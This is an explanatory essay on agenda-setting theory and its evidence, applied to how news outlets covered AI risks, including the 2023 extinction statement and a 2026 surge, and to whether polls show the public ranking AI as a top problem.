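# Agenda-setting theory and news coverage of AI risk

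## What is agenda-setting, and how strong is the evidence for it?

Agenda-setting theory, from communication research, holds that the issues news outlets cover most, and most prominently, become the issues the public ranks as most important. It makes no claim about which side people take on those issues. For example, a month of front-page stories on inflation may convince readers that inflation is the country's biggest problem without changing their views on interest rates. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, two American journalism scholars, named the theory and first tested it in a 1972 article, using interviews from the 1968 US presidential campaign.

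In *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, McCombs proposes that people learn from the news how important journalists think an issue is, along with the facts about it. They pick this up from cues repeated day after day, such as a story's place on the page, the size of its headline, and the minutes a newscast gives it. McCombs traces the idea to the American writer Walter Lippmann, whose *Public Opinion* (1922) opened with a chapter on "the pictures in our heads". Most citizens never see a war or a budget negotiation at first hand, so their picture of these events comes largely from the news. In 1963 the political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote, in a line textbooks still quote, that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

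An "agenda" here is a ranking of issues, whether or not anyone planned it. The media agenda ranks issues by how much and how prominently the news covers them. The public agenda ranks them by how many people name them as most important. The policy agenda consists of the issues that officials and legislators are working on. An issue's salience is its prominence in the news or its importance to the public. According to Weiss (2009), in *Agenda-Setting Theory*, Everett Rogers and James Dearing argued that scholars should study all three agendas together because influence can run between them in more than one direction. Most of the research still concerns how the news influences the public, and separate theories address how issues reach governments.

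Researchers usually measure the public agenda with a question from the polling company Gallup: "What is the most important problem facing this country today?" It has been the de facto standard in the United States since the 1960s, according to *What We Read, What We Search* (2018). Gallup offers no list of answers, and people name only what comes to mind first, so only a few issues can get many mentions. Someone who says they worry a great deal about AI when a pollster raises it may still answer "the cost of living" to the open question.

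### The Chapel Hill study

McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, between 18 September and 6 October 1968. They chose only people who had not yet committed to a candidate, because they expected these voters to be the most open to campaign news. They asked the voters what they were most concerned about, regardless of what politicians were saying, and which two or three things the government should concentrate on. They also analysed the political content of the nine news sources that served those voters: four local newspapers, the *New York Times*, the magazines *Time* and *Newsweek*, and the evening newscasts of NBC and CBS.

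They sorted the material into 15 categories, some for policy issues and some for other kinds of campaign news. They also divided the coverage into major items, such as lead stories and long reports, and shorter or less prominent minor items. Then they correlated the emphasis in the news with the emphasis in the voters' answers. A correlation of +1 means a perfect match, 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse relationship. The correlation was +.967 for major items and +.979 for minor items.

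A match that close could also arise if voters who leaned towards one candidate noticed mainly the news about that candidate and echoed the candidate's own priorities, a habit psychologists call selective perception. To test this, McCombs and Shaw compared how closely these voters' priorities correlated with all the political news and with the news about their preferred side alone. The correlation with all the news was stronger in 18 of 24 comparisons, which favours agenda-setting. However, the other six went the other way, and each comparison drew on a small group because the whole study had only 100 voters.

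The two authors cautioned that the correlations did not prove an agenda-setting effect. They said only that the evidence fitted the conditions one would expect if the effect existed. Later summaries tend to make stronger claims. Weiss, for example, credits the two authors with proposing a straightforward, one-way causal relationship.

### What goes into a correlation

Many later studies use a rank correlation to compare two rankings of issues. An invented example shows how much we can conclude from such a correlation. Suppose the news and the public rank five issues as follows.

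| Issue | Rank in the news | Rank among the public | Difference (d) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Crime | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Health care | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Immigration | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Education | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n²−1)), where n is the number of issues and Σd² is the sum of the last column. Here that gives 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90.

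So two lists that differ by one swap of neighbours score 0.90, which sounds like overwhelming evidence and rests on five data points. Five issues can come in 120 different orders, and five of those orders score 0.90 or higher, so pure chance would produce a match this good about 4% of the time. The figure is also fragile. If the public put the news's top issue last and kept the other four in the same order, the correlation would drop to exactly zero. (The example illustrates the method and does not recompute the 1972 result. Five issues without ties can only give values in steps of 0.1, so +.967 could not have come out of this sum.)

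Real studies often use lists this short. McCombs reports that in Pamplona, Spain, in 1995, residents' concern about six local issues correlated at +.90 with coverage in the leading daily paper, +.72 with coverage in its rival and +.66 with television news. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, in *Agenda-Setting Research*, give +.73, +.63 and +.56 for what appears to be the same survey. With only six issues, a modest difference in how researchers count coverage can produce a gap that large. One high correlation from one town is therefore weak evidence, and the case for the theory depends on how often the pattern recurs.

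### How large the effect usually is

McCombs counts more than 300 published studies of agenda-setting worldwide and reports that the vast majority of comparisons between the media and public agendas show correlations of +.50 or better. The correlations vary widely, however. In a 1986 mayoral election in Machida City, near Tokyo, the correlation was +.39. In Buenos Aires in 1997, it rose from +.43 in September to +.80 in October as the legislative elections approached. Two meta-analyses, Wanta and Ghanem (2007) and Luo and colleagues (2019), pooled the results of many studies and also found strong support for agenda-setting. *A Matter of Perspective?* (Geiß, 2022) reviews both and adds a qualification about the kind of study that produces the strong results.

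These studies compare the news as a whole with the public as a whole. Studies that follow individuals find smaller effects, or effects only under certain conditions. *Who Is Affecting Who*, for example, compares the news agenda with the separate agendas of 72,344 Twitter users. The average correlation was 0.20, too low to be statistically significant. About 30% of the users had agendas that significantly matched the news, and for 18% the relationship was negative. Both sets of findings can be true, because people's individual preoccupations largely cancel out in a group's ranking, while any influence the news has on everyone remains. A correlation of +.50 or +.80 for a whole population is therefore a poor guide to how strongly the news affects any one reader.

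Geiß also checked whether the choice of method could be producing the effect. He used surveys from the German elections of 2009, 2013 and 2017 to run 20 versions of the analysis, combining five study designs with four ways of estimating which news a respondent had encountered. The most detailed version gives every story a weight. A prominent story from the day before the interview, in an outlet the respondent uses every day, counts for 1, while a poorly placed story from eight days before, in an outlet used six days a week, counts for about 0.13. All 20 versions supported the hypothesis, although the size of the effect varied considerably with the design.

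In the individual-level versions, effects were also weaker at the later elections, though they did not decline steadily. That would fit an audience now spread across many more sources. *Is time of the essence?* (2026), a synthesis of seven theories of media effects with a combined sample of 525,670, also found that effect sizes shrank over the decades. But that finding is about media-effects research in general, so Geiß's German figures are more direct evidence on agenda-setting.

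### Does the news cause the public's priorities?

None of these correlations establishes the direction of influence. When an earthquake strikes or a war begins, journalists cover it and citizens worry about it, so the two lists would match even if coverage had no influence on the public. The news may also follow the public. Weiss notes that editors study ratings and market research and give audiences what they already want.

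Checking whether news coverage or public opinion changes first is a partial test of agenda-setting. *Network Analysis in Communication Research* (2026) reviews a comparison of US news with Gallup polls from 2007 to 2011. The comparison looked at pairs of issues that were prominent at the same time, and the yearly correlations between the news and the public ranged from .65 to .87. In six of nine tests with a time lag, the news appeared to lead the public. In two the public led, and in one the influence went both ways. This somewhat supports agenda-setting, but events could have driven both, with journalists reacting sooner than the public.

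Another answer is to find a case where events and coverage moved in different directions, as they did in Texas in the early 1990s. Between 1992 and 1994, the share of Texans who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2% to more than a third while crime rates fell. Weaver and colleagues cite work by Salma Ghanem, which found that the pattern of crime coverage in Texas newspapers correlated with the trend in concern at +.70. Rising crime can't explain that correlation, but politicians who campaigned on crime might, since they could have stirred up both the press and voters.

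In experiments reported in *Experimental Demonstrations of the “Not-So-Minimal” Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) found that television newscasts strongly affected which problems viewers considered important. In the experiments Iyengar and Kinder later described in *News That Matters*, the researchers altered the order and emphasis of stories in real broadcasts without the viewers noticing. Because the researchers decided who saw what, neither outside events nor the viewers' own interests can explain the difference. In *Messages received* (1993), the political scientist Larry Bartels judged such laboratory work the most convincing evidence of media effects yet, but said its main weakness was that people in a laboratory may not behave as they do at home, where they can change the channel or leave the room.

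In *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) report comparable experiments on the news itself, at a national scale. They spent nearly five years recruiting 48 mostly small American outlets. For each experiment, two to five outlets agreed to write articles on a subject within one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and randomly chose one of them for the articles to run. They ran 35 experiments between October 2014 and March 2016 and counted Twitter posts about the whole policy area, not just about the articles' subjects.

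Posts rose by 19.4% on the first day. Over the week, the increase totaled 62.7% of a normal day's volume, or 13,166 extra posts, and by the sixth day the effect had faded to about zero. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly, as did men and women. This is a large response to a handful of articles in small outlets. Because the week was chosen at random, the usual objections that events or audience demand explain the increase do not apply.

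The evidence that news can direct attention is strong, but the evidence that it reorders national priorities over months or years is still mostly correlational. In their experiment, King, Schneer and White measured what people talked about for only a few days, mostly in quiet news weeks because their search for pairs of similar weeks tended to select them. No one has shown experimentally that a burst of stories changes a whole nation's answer to the most-important-problem question, which is about the issue people rank first.

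### The second level: which aspects of an issue

First-level agenda-setting is the transfer of an issue's salience from the news to the public. Since the 1990s, researchers have extended the theory to the salience of particular aspects of an issue, which they call attributes. This is known as second-level, or attribute, agenda-setting. On this account, a newspaper that covers AI mainly through job losses should leave its readers thinking of AI mainly as a matter of jobs.

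McCombs reports that one study found a correlation of +.78 between how Japanese newspapers presented global environmental problems and how Tokyo residents thought about eight aspects of them. On social media, the news also seems to have more influence than official statements. *Second-level agenda-setting effects of news media* (2025) compares the two across three platforms and finds only a small effect from government policy announcements.

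The aspects of an issue that the media emphasize can also affect how important people consider the whole issue. In Ghanem's Texas data, stories that presented crime as a threat to the average person correlated with public concern at +.78, somewhat more strongly than crime coverage in general. Texans worried about daylight robberies of ordinary people, but not especially about gang fights in New York. Before Germany's 1990 national election, the tabloid *Bild* ran more and more stories about the former East Germany, yet its readers came to consider the region's problems less important. Klaus Schoenbach and Holli Semetko, whose study Weaver and colleagues describe, attributed this to the stories' relentlessly optimistic tone.

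This is close to framing, which the political scientist Robert Entman defined as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient to promote a particular definition of a problem, its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. McCombs treats framing as a kind of attribute agenda-setting. Others object that many frames are arguments, which are more than features of an issue. For example, "guns deter crime" is a frame in the gun-control debate, but is hard to call an attribute of gun control. Dietram Scheufele objects on psychological grounds that agenda-setting works by making an issue easier to recall, whereas a frame changes how people interpret what they hear, even if they recall it no more easily.

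The objectors have the stronger case, at least on measurement. Counting how many AI stories mention job losses measures the salience of an attribute, but not whether those stories treat the losses as a scandal or as a necessary sacrifice for progress. Readers may well care about the difference.

If the news can shape how people see an issue, Cohen's distinction between what to think and what to think about becomes less clear. Priming, the tendency of people to judge leaders by the issues the news has recently made salient, makes it less clear still. Weiss goes further, saying that hundreds of studies since the mid-1980s show that the media also tell people what to think.

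Recent experiments give that claim less support. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments run with Focus Online, a large German news site, on more than 15,000 participants. The experiments randomly assigned participants to see true or false news on crime, the economy, the environment or gender equity. The news had large effects on participants' factual beliefs but about zero effect on their political attitudes and policy preferences, at least in the short term. The experiments did not measure which issues people ranked highest, so they don't test agenda-setting itself, but they suggest that Cohen's distinction still holds to some extent.

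### When the effect appears, and when it fails

Agenda-setting affects some people more than others. McCombs explains the variation by need for orientation, a person's wish for guidance on a topic. The need is low when a topic seems irrelevant to someone, and that person pays little attention to news about it. It is moderate when the topic seems relevant but the person feels they already understand it, and high when the topic seems relevant and the person feels uncertain about it. McCombs gives the following figures for voters who followed an election.

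| | Low need | Moderate need | High need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent users of political news | 54% | 63% | 74% |
| Agenda-setting correlation, television | +.05 | +.41 | +.55 |
| Agenda-setting correlation, newspapers | +.29 | +.59 | +.68 |

Among people with a low need for orientation, the effect nearly disappears for television, but some remains for newspapers. This pattern fits the theory, but people with a high need also consume more news, so we can't use the table to separate the influence of their wish for guidance from that of their greater exposure.

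Trust in the news source also matters. In the 1994 race for mayor of Taipei, voters' images of the candidates correlated with the descriptions in two newspapers (+.59 to +.75), but not significantly with those on television news. McCombs attributes this to voters knowing that the government and the ruling party controlled all three television stations. Differences between countries also suggest that trust matters. Hong Tien Vu and colleagues found that the strength of agenda-setting across 16 nations varied with economic development and media freedom, and with people's age, education and political ideology (University of Kansas, 2018, *Study shows how media's influence on public opinion varies by country*).

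Agenda-setting's best-known failure came during the scandal over President Bill Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky, a White House intern. American news organisations covered it for months, so heavily that people at the time described the coverage as "all Monica, all the time". According to McCombs, the public overwhelmingly saw the scandal as irrelevant to judging how well Clinton was governing. He concludes that the media set the agenda only when citizens see the news as relevant to them.

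That may well be right, but the case is awkward for the theory. Weaver and colleagues list government scandal among the subjects on which agenda-setting should be strongest, because most people have no direct experience of it and depend on the news. This scandal received enormous coverage, yet the effect did not appear. Low relevance could explain the result, but the explanation is circular if researchers infer low relevance from the missing effect. To predict whether heavy coverage of a new issue will make the public consider it more important, they would have to measure how relevant people find the issue, and how uncertain they are about it, before the coverage begins.

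## Which AI risks has the news put forward, and who put them there?

Journalists were writing about AI and human extinction years before ChatGPT, though not often. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched the news database Nexis for English-language articles that mention AI together with "existential risk", the usual name for a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The search found more than 2,000 articles published between 2005 and 8 June 2023, with numbers starting to climb around 2017. A narrower search of UK newspapers found about 200, the earliest from 2007. The UK articles repeatedly mention the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the astronomer Martin Rees and, from the mid-2010s, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

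### The letter and the statement of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The physicist Max Tegmark, the institute's president, started the letter, and more than a thousand researchers, executives and public figures signed it. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) says that much media attention then turned to long-term risks and the fear of extinction. Opponents replied at once. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher known for her work on bias, and her co-authors called for attention to concrete, immediate risks instead.

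In early May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, left Google and warned of existential risk. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the 2023 extinction statement. Hundreds of executives and academics signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They declared in a single sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as "pandemics and nuclear war".

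The organisers deliberately kept the May statement to one sentence. The signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it, according to CJR's *Q&A* (2023), an interview in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told the *New York Times* that listing 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message. Unlike the March letter, which made a specific demand that people could oppose as impractical, the May statement proposes no policy. It addresses only how high the issue should rank, so it is almost purely an attempt to raise the issue's salience.

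Press reports stressed the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and that people building the technology had signed. The *Guardian* report that Nerlich quotes has both. BBC News also summarised the center's examples of what could go wrong: chemical weapons, misinformation that destabilises society, surveillance by whoever controls the AI, and humans becoming dependent on machines. Several of these are not obviously routes to extinction, so readers of that story also met more familiar risks. Other outlets gave space to doubters. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* cited the linguist Emily Bender, who thought the warnings distracted from the companies' own practices, and *Nature* ran an editorial under the headline "Stop Talking About Tomorrow's AI Doomsday When AI Poses Risks Today". By contrast, *TIME*'s June cover read "The End of Humanity", with the letters A and I highlighted,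 according to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*.

### How much coverage there has been

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, analysed 5,846 articles from the months around ChatGPT's launch. Media attention to AI rose tenfold, and the share of articles with language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. That works out to roughly twelve times as many articles with such language, mostly because there was more AI news rather than because its tone was darker. The researchers also noticed more references to "AI risks" that never explained what the risk was.

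According to The Conversation's *How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea*, newspaper articles about an apocalypse rarely mentioned AI until 2015. In 2023, for the first time, more of them mentioned AI than nuclear concerns.

It is hard to find a single count of AI or extinction coverage that runs from early 2023 into 2026, and the evidence for the latest surge is mostly commentary. Kurtz (2026), in *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee's viral post*, describes how a viral warning in September 2026 by Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, set off a flood of extinction stories. Bonilla (2026), writing on a conservative media-criticism site in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, called AI danger the "consensus top story" of the American evening newscasts. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The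 World'*, complained of weeks of doomsday reporting and blamed the technology industry for it. These accounts are not measurements, but the critics agreed that the story was everywhere even though their complaints differed.

### Which risks the articles describe

Second-level agenda-setting is about which aspects of AI the news makes salient. A count of articles doesn't show this, so researchers use content analysis, in which they sort a large sample of articles into categories and report how common each one is.

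The broadest such study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), draws on 42,853 English-language articles about AI that national news outlets published online between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, summarise every negative impact each article reported, which yielded 47,731 impacts from 16,312 articles in 27 countries. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the impacts by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest using the same categories.

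| Risk category | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

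The shares add up to more than 100% because one article can report several kinds of risk. Existential risk ranks fifth of six at 7.2%, about a seventh of the share for societal risk. That 7.2% is a share of only the articles that report some harm. It amounts to about 1,180 articles, or under 3% of the AI articles in the full sample. Allaham and colleagues concluded that news coverage focused more on tangible, present risks than on public figures' statements about superintelligence.

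When the researchers compared GPT-4o's sorting with their own, it scored 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and about 15% of its labels were plainly wrong. They therefore dropped six of their twelve categories, keeping those in which the model found at least 70% of the relevant cases. Errors of that size could not close a gap between 51% and 7%, but they could easily reverse the order of content safety and existential risk, which are one point apart.

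Societal risks received the most coverage in all six world regions, from 43.0% in the Middle East to 55.6% in Africa. Coverage of existential risk was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9%, compared with 6.7% in North America and even less in Africa. Right-leaning outlets covered existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%) and environmental risks much less often (0.7% versus 2.4%). In Oceania, 23.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets covered existential risk, but the sample included very few right-leaning outlets there.

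*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined six countries in more detail. It used the same news database and period, so the results are not independent confirmation. It sorted the harms reported in 12,385 articles into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o did much better with these categories, scoring 0.90 against 300 hand-sorted examples. The table gives the share of each country's articles that covered the four domains with the fullest figures.

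| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxicity | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |

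Socioeconomic harm got the most coverage in the United States and South Africa, and malicious use got the most in the other four countries. Privacy and over-reliance on AI got the least coverage in all six countries, and over-reliance and related risks appeared in only 9.3% of articles overall. Extinction is grouped under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", along with problems such as chatbots whose guardrails break easily. That category reached 21.4% in Israel and 20.0% in the United States, but those figures don't measure the share of stories about extinction.

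The American part of the sample shows how much a category can hide. Right-leaning outlets covered malicious use in 43.1% of their articles and left-leaning outlets in 36.2%, which looks like a shared worry. But the right-leaning outlets meant governments or companies making AI "woke" and suppressing conservative views, while the left-leaning ones meant extremists using AI to spread conspiracy theories. Under system safety, the right-leaning outlets concentrated on mass harm and extinction and the left-leaning ones on unreliable products. (Right-leaning outlets supplied only about 6% of the American articles, so these contrasts rest on some 460 stories.)

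American AI news can also sound more worried about AI than it is. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used language models to extract the implied lesson of 8,924 AI stories published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 large outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American stories were more likely to carry a lesson of caution, by 15.1 percentage points. But North American outlets were often negative on other subjects too, with a negative tone in 33.1% of their AI stories and 40.8% of their other stories. After adjusting for tone, the gap in cautionary lessons shrank to 5.0 points, so most of it goes with a general habit of negative reporting.

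All of these studies measure the media agenda, not its effect on readers. They count an article the same no matter how many people read it. Most also ignore prominence, so a *TIME* cover and a short item on an inside page each count as one article. Paywalls kept many leading newspapers out of the two studies by Allaham and colleagues. The samples end in autumn 2024, so we can't tell from them whether existential risk still ranks low in September 2026.

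### Who supplies the extinction story

News organisations decide what to publish, but they depend on other people for material. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that nearly 60% of British news articles about AI in 2018 concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements, and that 33% of the sources came from industry, almost twice academia's share. Critics at the time complained that relying on outside sources made coverage too cheerful, though many now complain that it makes coverage too apocalyptic.

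In one version of the complaint, Freethink argues that a small, connected community from two movements shapes the discussion of AI risk, and that reporters should tell their audiences so. One is the rationality community, which grew up around online forums on reasoning and AI. The other is effective altruism, whose members try to do the most good per dollar or hour and often give priority to existential risks.

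Another version blames company leaders. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* compares them to tobacco executives, but argues that they probably saw how powerful the story was and pushed it, rather than following a secret plan. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, makes the case from the left, pointing to data centres and military AI. From the right, Bonilla accuses the networks of helping the industry achieve "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established firms from competitors. Testing whether extinction stories crowd out concern about present harms would require evidence about audiences.

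The study by Bruinsma and colleagues is one of the few that record who makes the arguments. They searched leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 for opinion pieces and found 74 that were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of these, people in business 15, politicians 14, non-governmental organisations 10, and mixed teams from business and universities the other four. Three readers then judged the core argument of each piece and found that 31 concerned a short-term risk, 11 a long-term or existential risk, and 32 no risk.

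Arguments about both short-term and long-term risk became more common after ChatGPT, but those about short-term risk increased much more steeply, which suggests that extinction did not take over the debate. No politician wrote about long-term risk. The study's conclusion that academics led the debate seems fair for opinion pages, where outsiders submit texts and editors choose among them, but it may not hold for news reports, and the sample of 74 articles is small.

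Academics wrote eight of the 11 Swedish pieces on long-term risk, and business authors wrote one on their own. One mathematician wrote four, while computer scientists, the largest academic group overall, wrote none. A few committed scholars therefore supplied much of the argument about extinction in Sweden, and companies supplied little of it.

The British record also supports the idea of a small network better than that of an industry distraction. In 2014, more than a year before OpenAI was founded, Tegmark, Hawking and two other scientists warned in the *Independent* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be humanity's worst mistake. Company leaders did not invent the story, although their signatures in May 2023 surely helped to make it front-page news. AlgorithmWatch's milder claim, that company leaders found an existing story useful, is harder to rule out.

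Defenders of the coverage point to signatories with no AI company to promote. Hinton had just left Google, and Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal who shared the Turing Award in computing with him, signed too. But a signatory could be independent of the companies and still have ties to the network. Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist at Berkeley who also signed, had co-written the 2014 article with Tegmark.

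Warnings about AI can merit news coverage even if they are wrong. CJR argues that once experts are seriously debating whether AI threatens human existence, it is an existential question, and reporters may have to get used to covering it as one. John Mecklin, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought the warnings would be useful if they led governments to take the possible downsides seriously. Veterans of the project that built the first atomic bomb founded his magazine in 1945, an earlier case of inventors raising the alarm. These are good reasons to report such warnings, but not to report them without scrutiny. Linehan (2026) complained in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, during the September surge, that coverage of the debate left readers short of answers. Reporters could start by saying who is behind a warning, as Freethink asks.

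## Has coverage made the public rank AI risk higher?

In the autumn of 2026 most Americans told pollsters that AI worried them, but almost none named it as the country's biggest problem. Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, the month of the surge in extinction stories. Its report, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 38% were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to the Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

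Gallup's open-ended question gives a very different result. *Most Important Problem* has no category for AI. The nearest one, "advancement of computers/technology", drew 1% in both August and September. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, and 13% named the high cost of living. In an earlier release covering January to July (Gallup, 2026), the technology category reached 1% only in April and stayed below 0.5% in the other months. The share may therefore have risen slightly in late summer. But Gallup rounds its figures, so 1% could be anything from 0.5% to just under 1.5%, and the true share could have more than doubled between August and September without changing the published number.

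### AI as a voting issue

AI fell between these extremes in polls before the November midterm elections. AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults in October which issues were among the most important to their vote, and EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives the results for five issues. The table compares these with the closest categories in Gallup's September figures.

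| Issue | Named unprompted as a top problem (Gallup) | Among the most important to their vote (AP-NORC) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | 13% | 84% |
| Economy in general | 11% | 85% |
| War with Iran / in the Middle East | 7% | 64% |
| Health care | 3% | 69% |
| AI / technology | 1% | 35% |

AI ranks last of the five issues in both columns. But a third of Americans counted it among the issues that mattered to their vote, close to the share who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned. Health care has a similar gap, since more than two-thirds of people considered it important but 3% named it in answer to Gallup's question. A low score on that question is therefore normal even for issues people care about a lot. In September, crime and climate change also stood at 1%.

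Other surveys also put the economy first. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, health care and the Iran war as the leading priorities in Gallup's pre-election poll. *Economy Is Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, found that 84% of registered voters considered the economy very important to their vote. According to EconoTimes, 30% of registered voters in Gallup's poll rated data-centre construction extremely important, compared with 47% for Iran. Data centres are the part of the AI industry that can be built near people's homes, and 72% of Quinnipiac's respondents opposed having one in their community.

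In July, Pew had also asked 2,779 registered voters an open question about which one issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to discuss. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda et al., 2026) reports that 29% gave an economic answer, 9% named government ethics and reform, and 7% named immigration. AI was not among the answers that reached 4%. In the same survey, 51% of adults said they agreed with neither party on AI policy, the highest figure for any of the 12 policy areas Pew asked about. The next highest was 33%, for the budget deficit. This may be part of the reason AI ranks low. If voters can't tell the parties apart on an issue, they have little reason to vote on it, and campaign reporters have little conflict to write about.

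### Why the answers differ

A pollster who asks how concerned people are about AI raises the subject for them, and they can be concerned about many things at once. Quinnipiac's wording also made concern easy to express, because it asked about future systems that "could potentially" threaten human survival. Someone who puts the chance of that at 1% could honestly answer "somewhat concerned". On Gallup's open question, AI competes with every other issue. Gallup accepts more than one answer, but its September percentages add up to 133%, so most people still named only one problem.

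Few people choose AI as the top issue even when a pollster reminds them of it, so forgetting about AI is only part of the explanation. In May 2026, the polling project Navigator Research gave 1,500 likely voters in competitive congressional districts a list of issues that included AI. When they could choose only one as the top issue for Congress, 1% chose AI and only 2% chose the conflict with Iran (Navigator Research, *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines 5.14.26*, 2026). This poll came before the September surge, and nobody seems to have repeated it since.

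The gap between concern and priority is clearest when AI is compared with immigration. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from early October, 84% of voters considered AI a threat to American workers and 60% said the same of illegal immigration, according to a Taiwanese outlet's summary, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). Yet in Gallup's September survey, ten times as many people named immigration as named technology. A smaller group who feel strongly about an issue can put it higher on the public agenda than a large majority who are uneasy. Ranking AI low isn't necessarily a mistake. The Taiwanese article quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has written some of the best-known warnings about AI, as saying that AI is not most Americans' top concern and should not be.

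Gallup may also have counted some AI worries in other categories. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year. If one of these workers tells Gallup that the biggest problem is "people losing their jobs", Gallup presumably counts the answer under unemployment. But unemployment drew only 1% in September, so even if all of those people had AI in mind, AI's total would be about 2%. More AI worries could be in "economy in general", which is a much larger and vaguer category. Gallup could find out by counting every answer that mentions AI, whatever its category.

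### Does the 1% count against agenda-setting?

First-level agenda-setting predicts that AI's rank among the public's concerns will follow its rank in the news. To test that, we would need to know AI's share of all news, but the evidence for the September surge is mostly commentary. AI could easily have led the evening newscasts for a few weeks and still made up a small share of the year's news. The same year included a war with Iran, a long squeeze on household budgets and a midterm campaign. If AI ranked well below those in total coverage, the theory would predict roughly the low rank the polls show.

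The share of Americans who named war in the Middle East as a top problem rose from 3% in July to 7% in September. Since only 7% named a war that the United States is fighting, a technology issue was never likely to reach 20% in a month.

Public opinion changed little, which is harder to explain. Gallup's technology category stood at 1% in both August and September, the month of the surge, although some of the September interviews may have taken place too early to reflect it. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from its March poll. Even concern about losing control of AI may have been flat for years. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites polls from 2023 and 2025 in which about 60% of people were concerned about it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of October 2026, 62% worried that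 AI could escape control and endanger humanity's future. These polls used different questions, and some covered other countries, so they can't rule out a modest rise, but they make a large one unlikely.

Of the public's worries about AI, job loss is the one that has clearly grown. This fits second-level agenda-setting fairly well, since job losses belong to the group of harms the news has covered most. But workers also see what AI does at the office and hear about layoffs from friends. The seven-point rise Gallup measured could come from the news, from these experiences, or from both.

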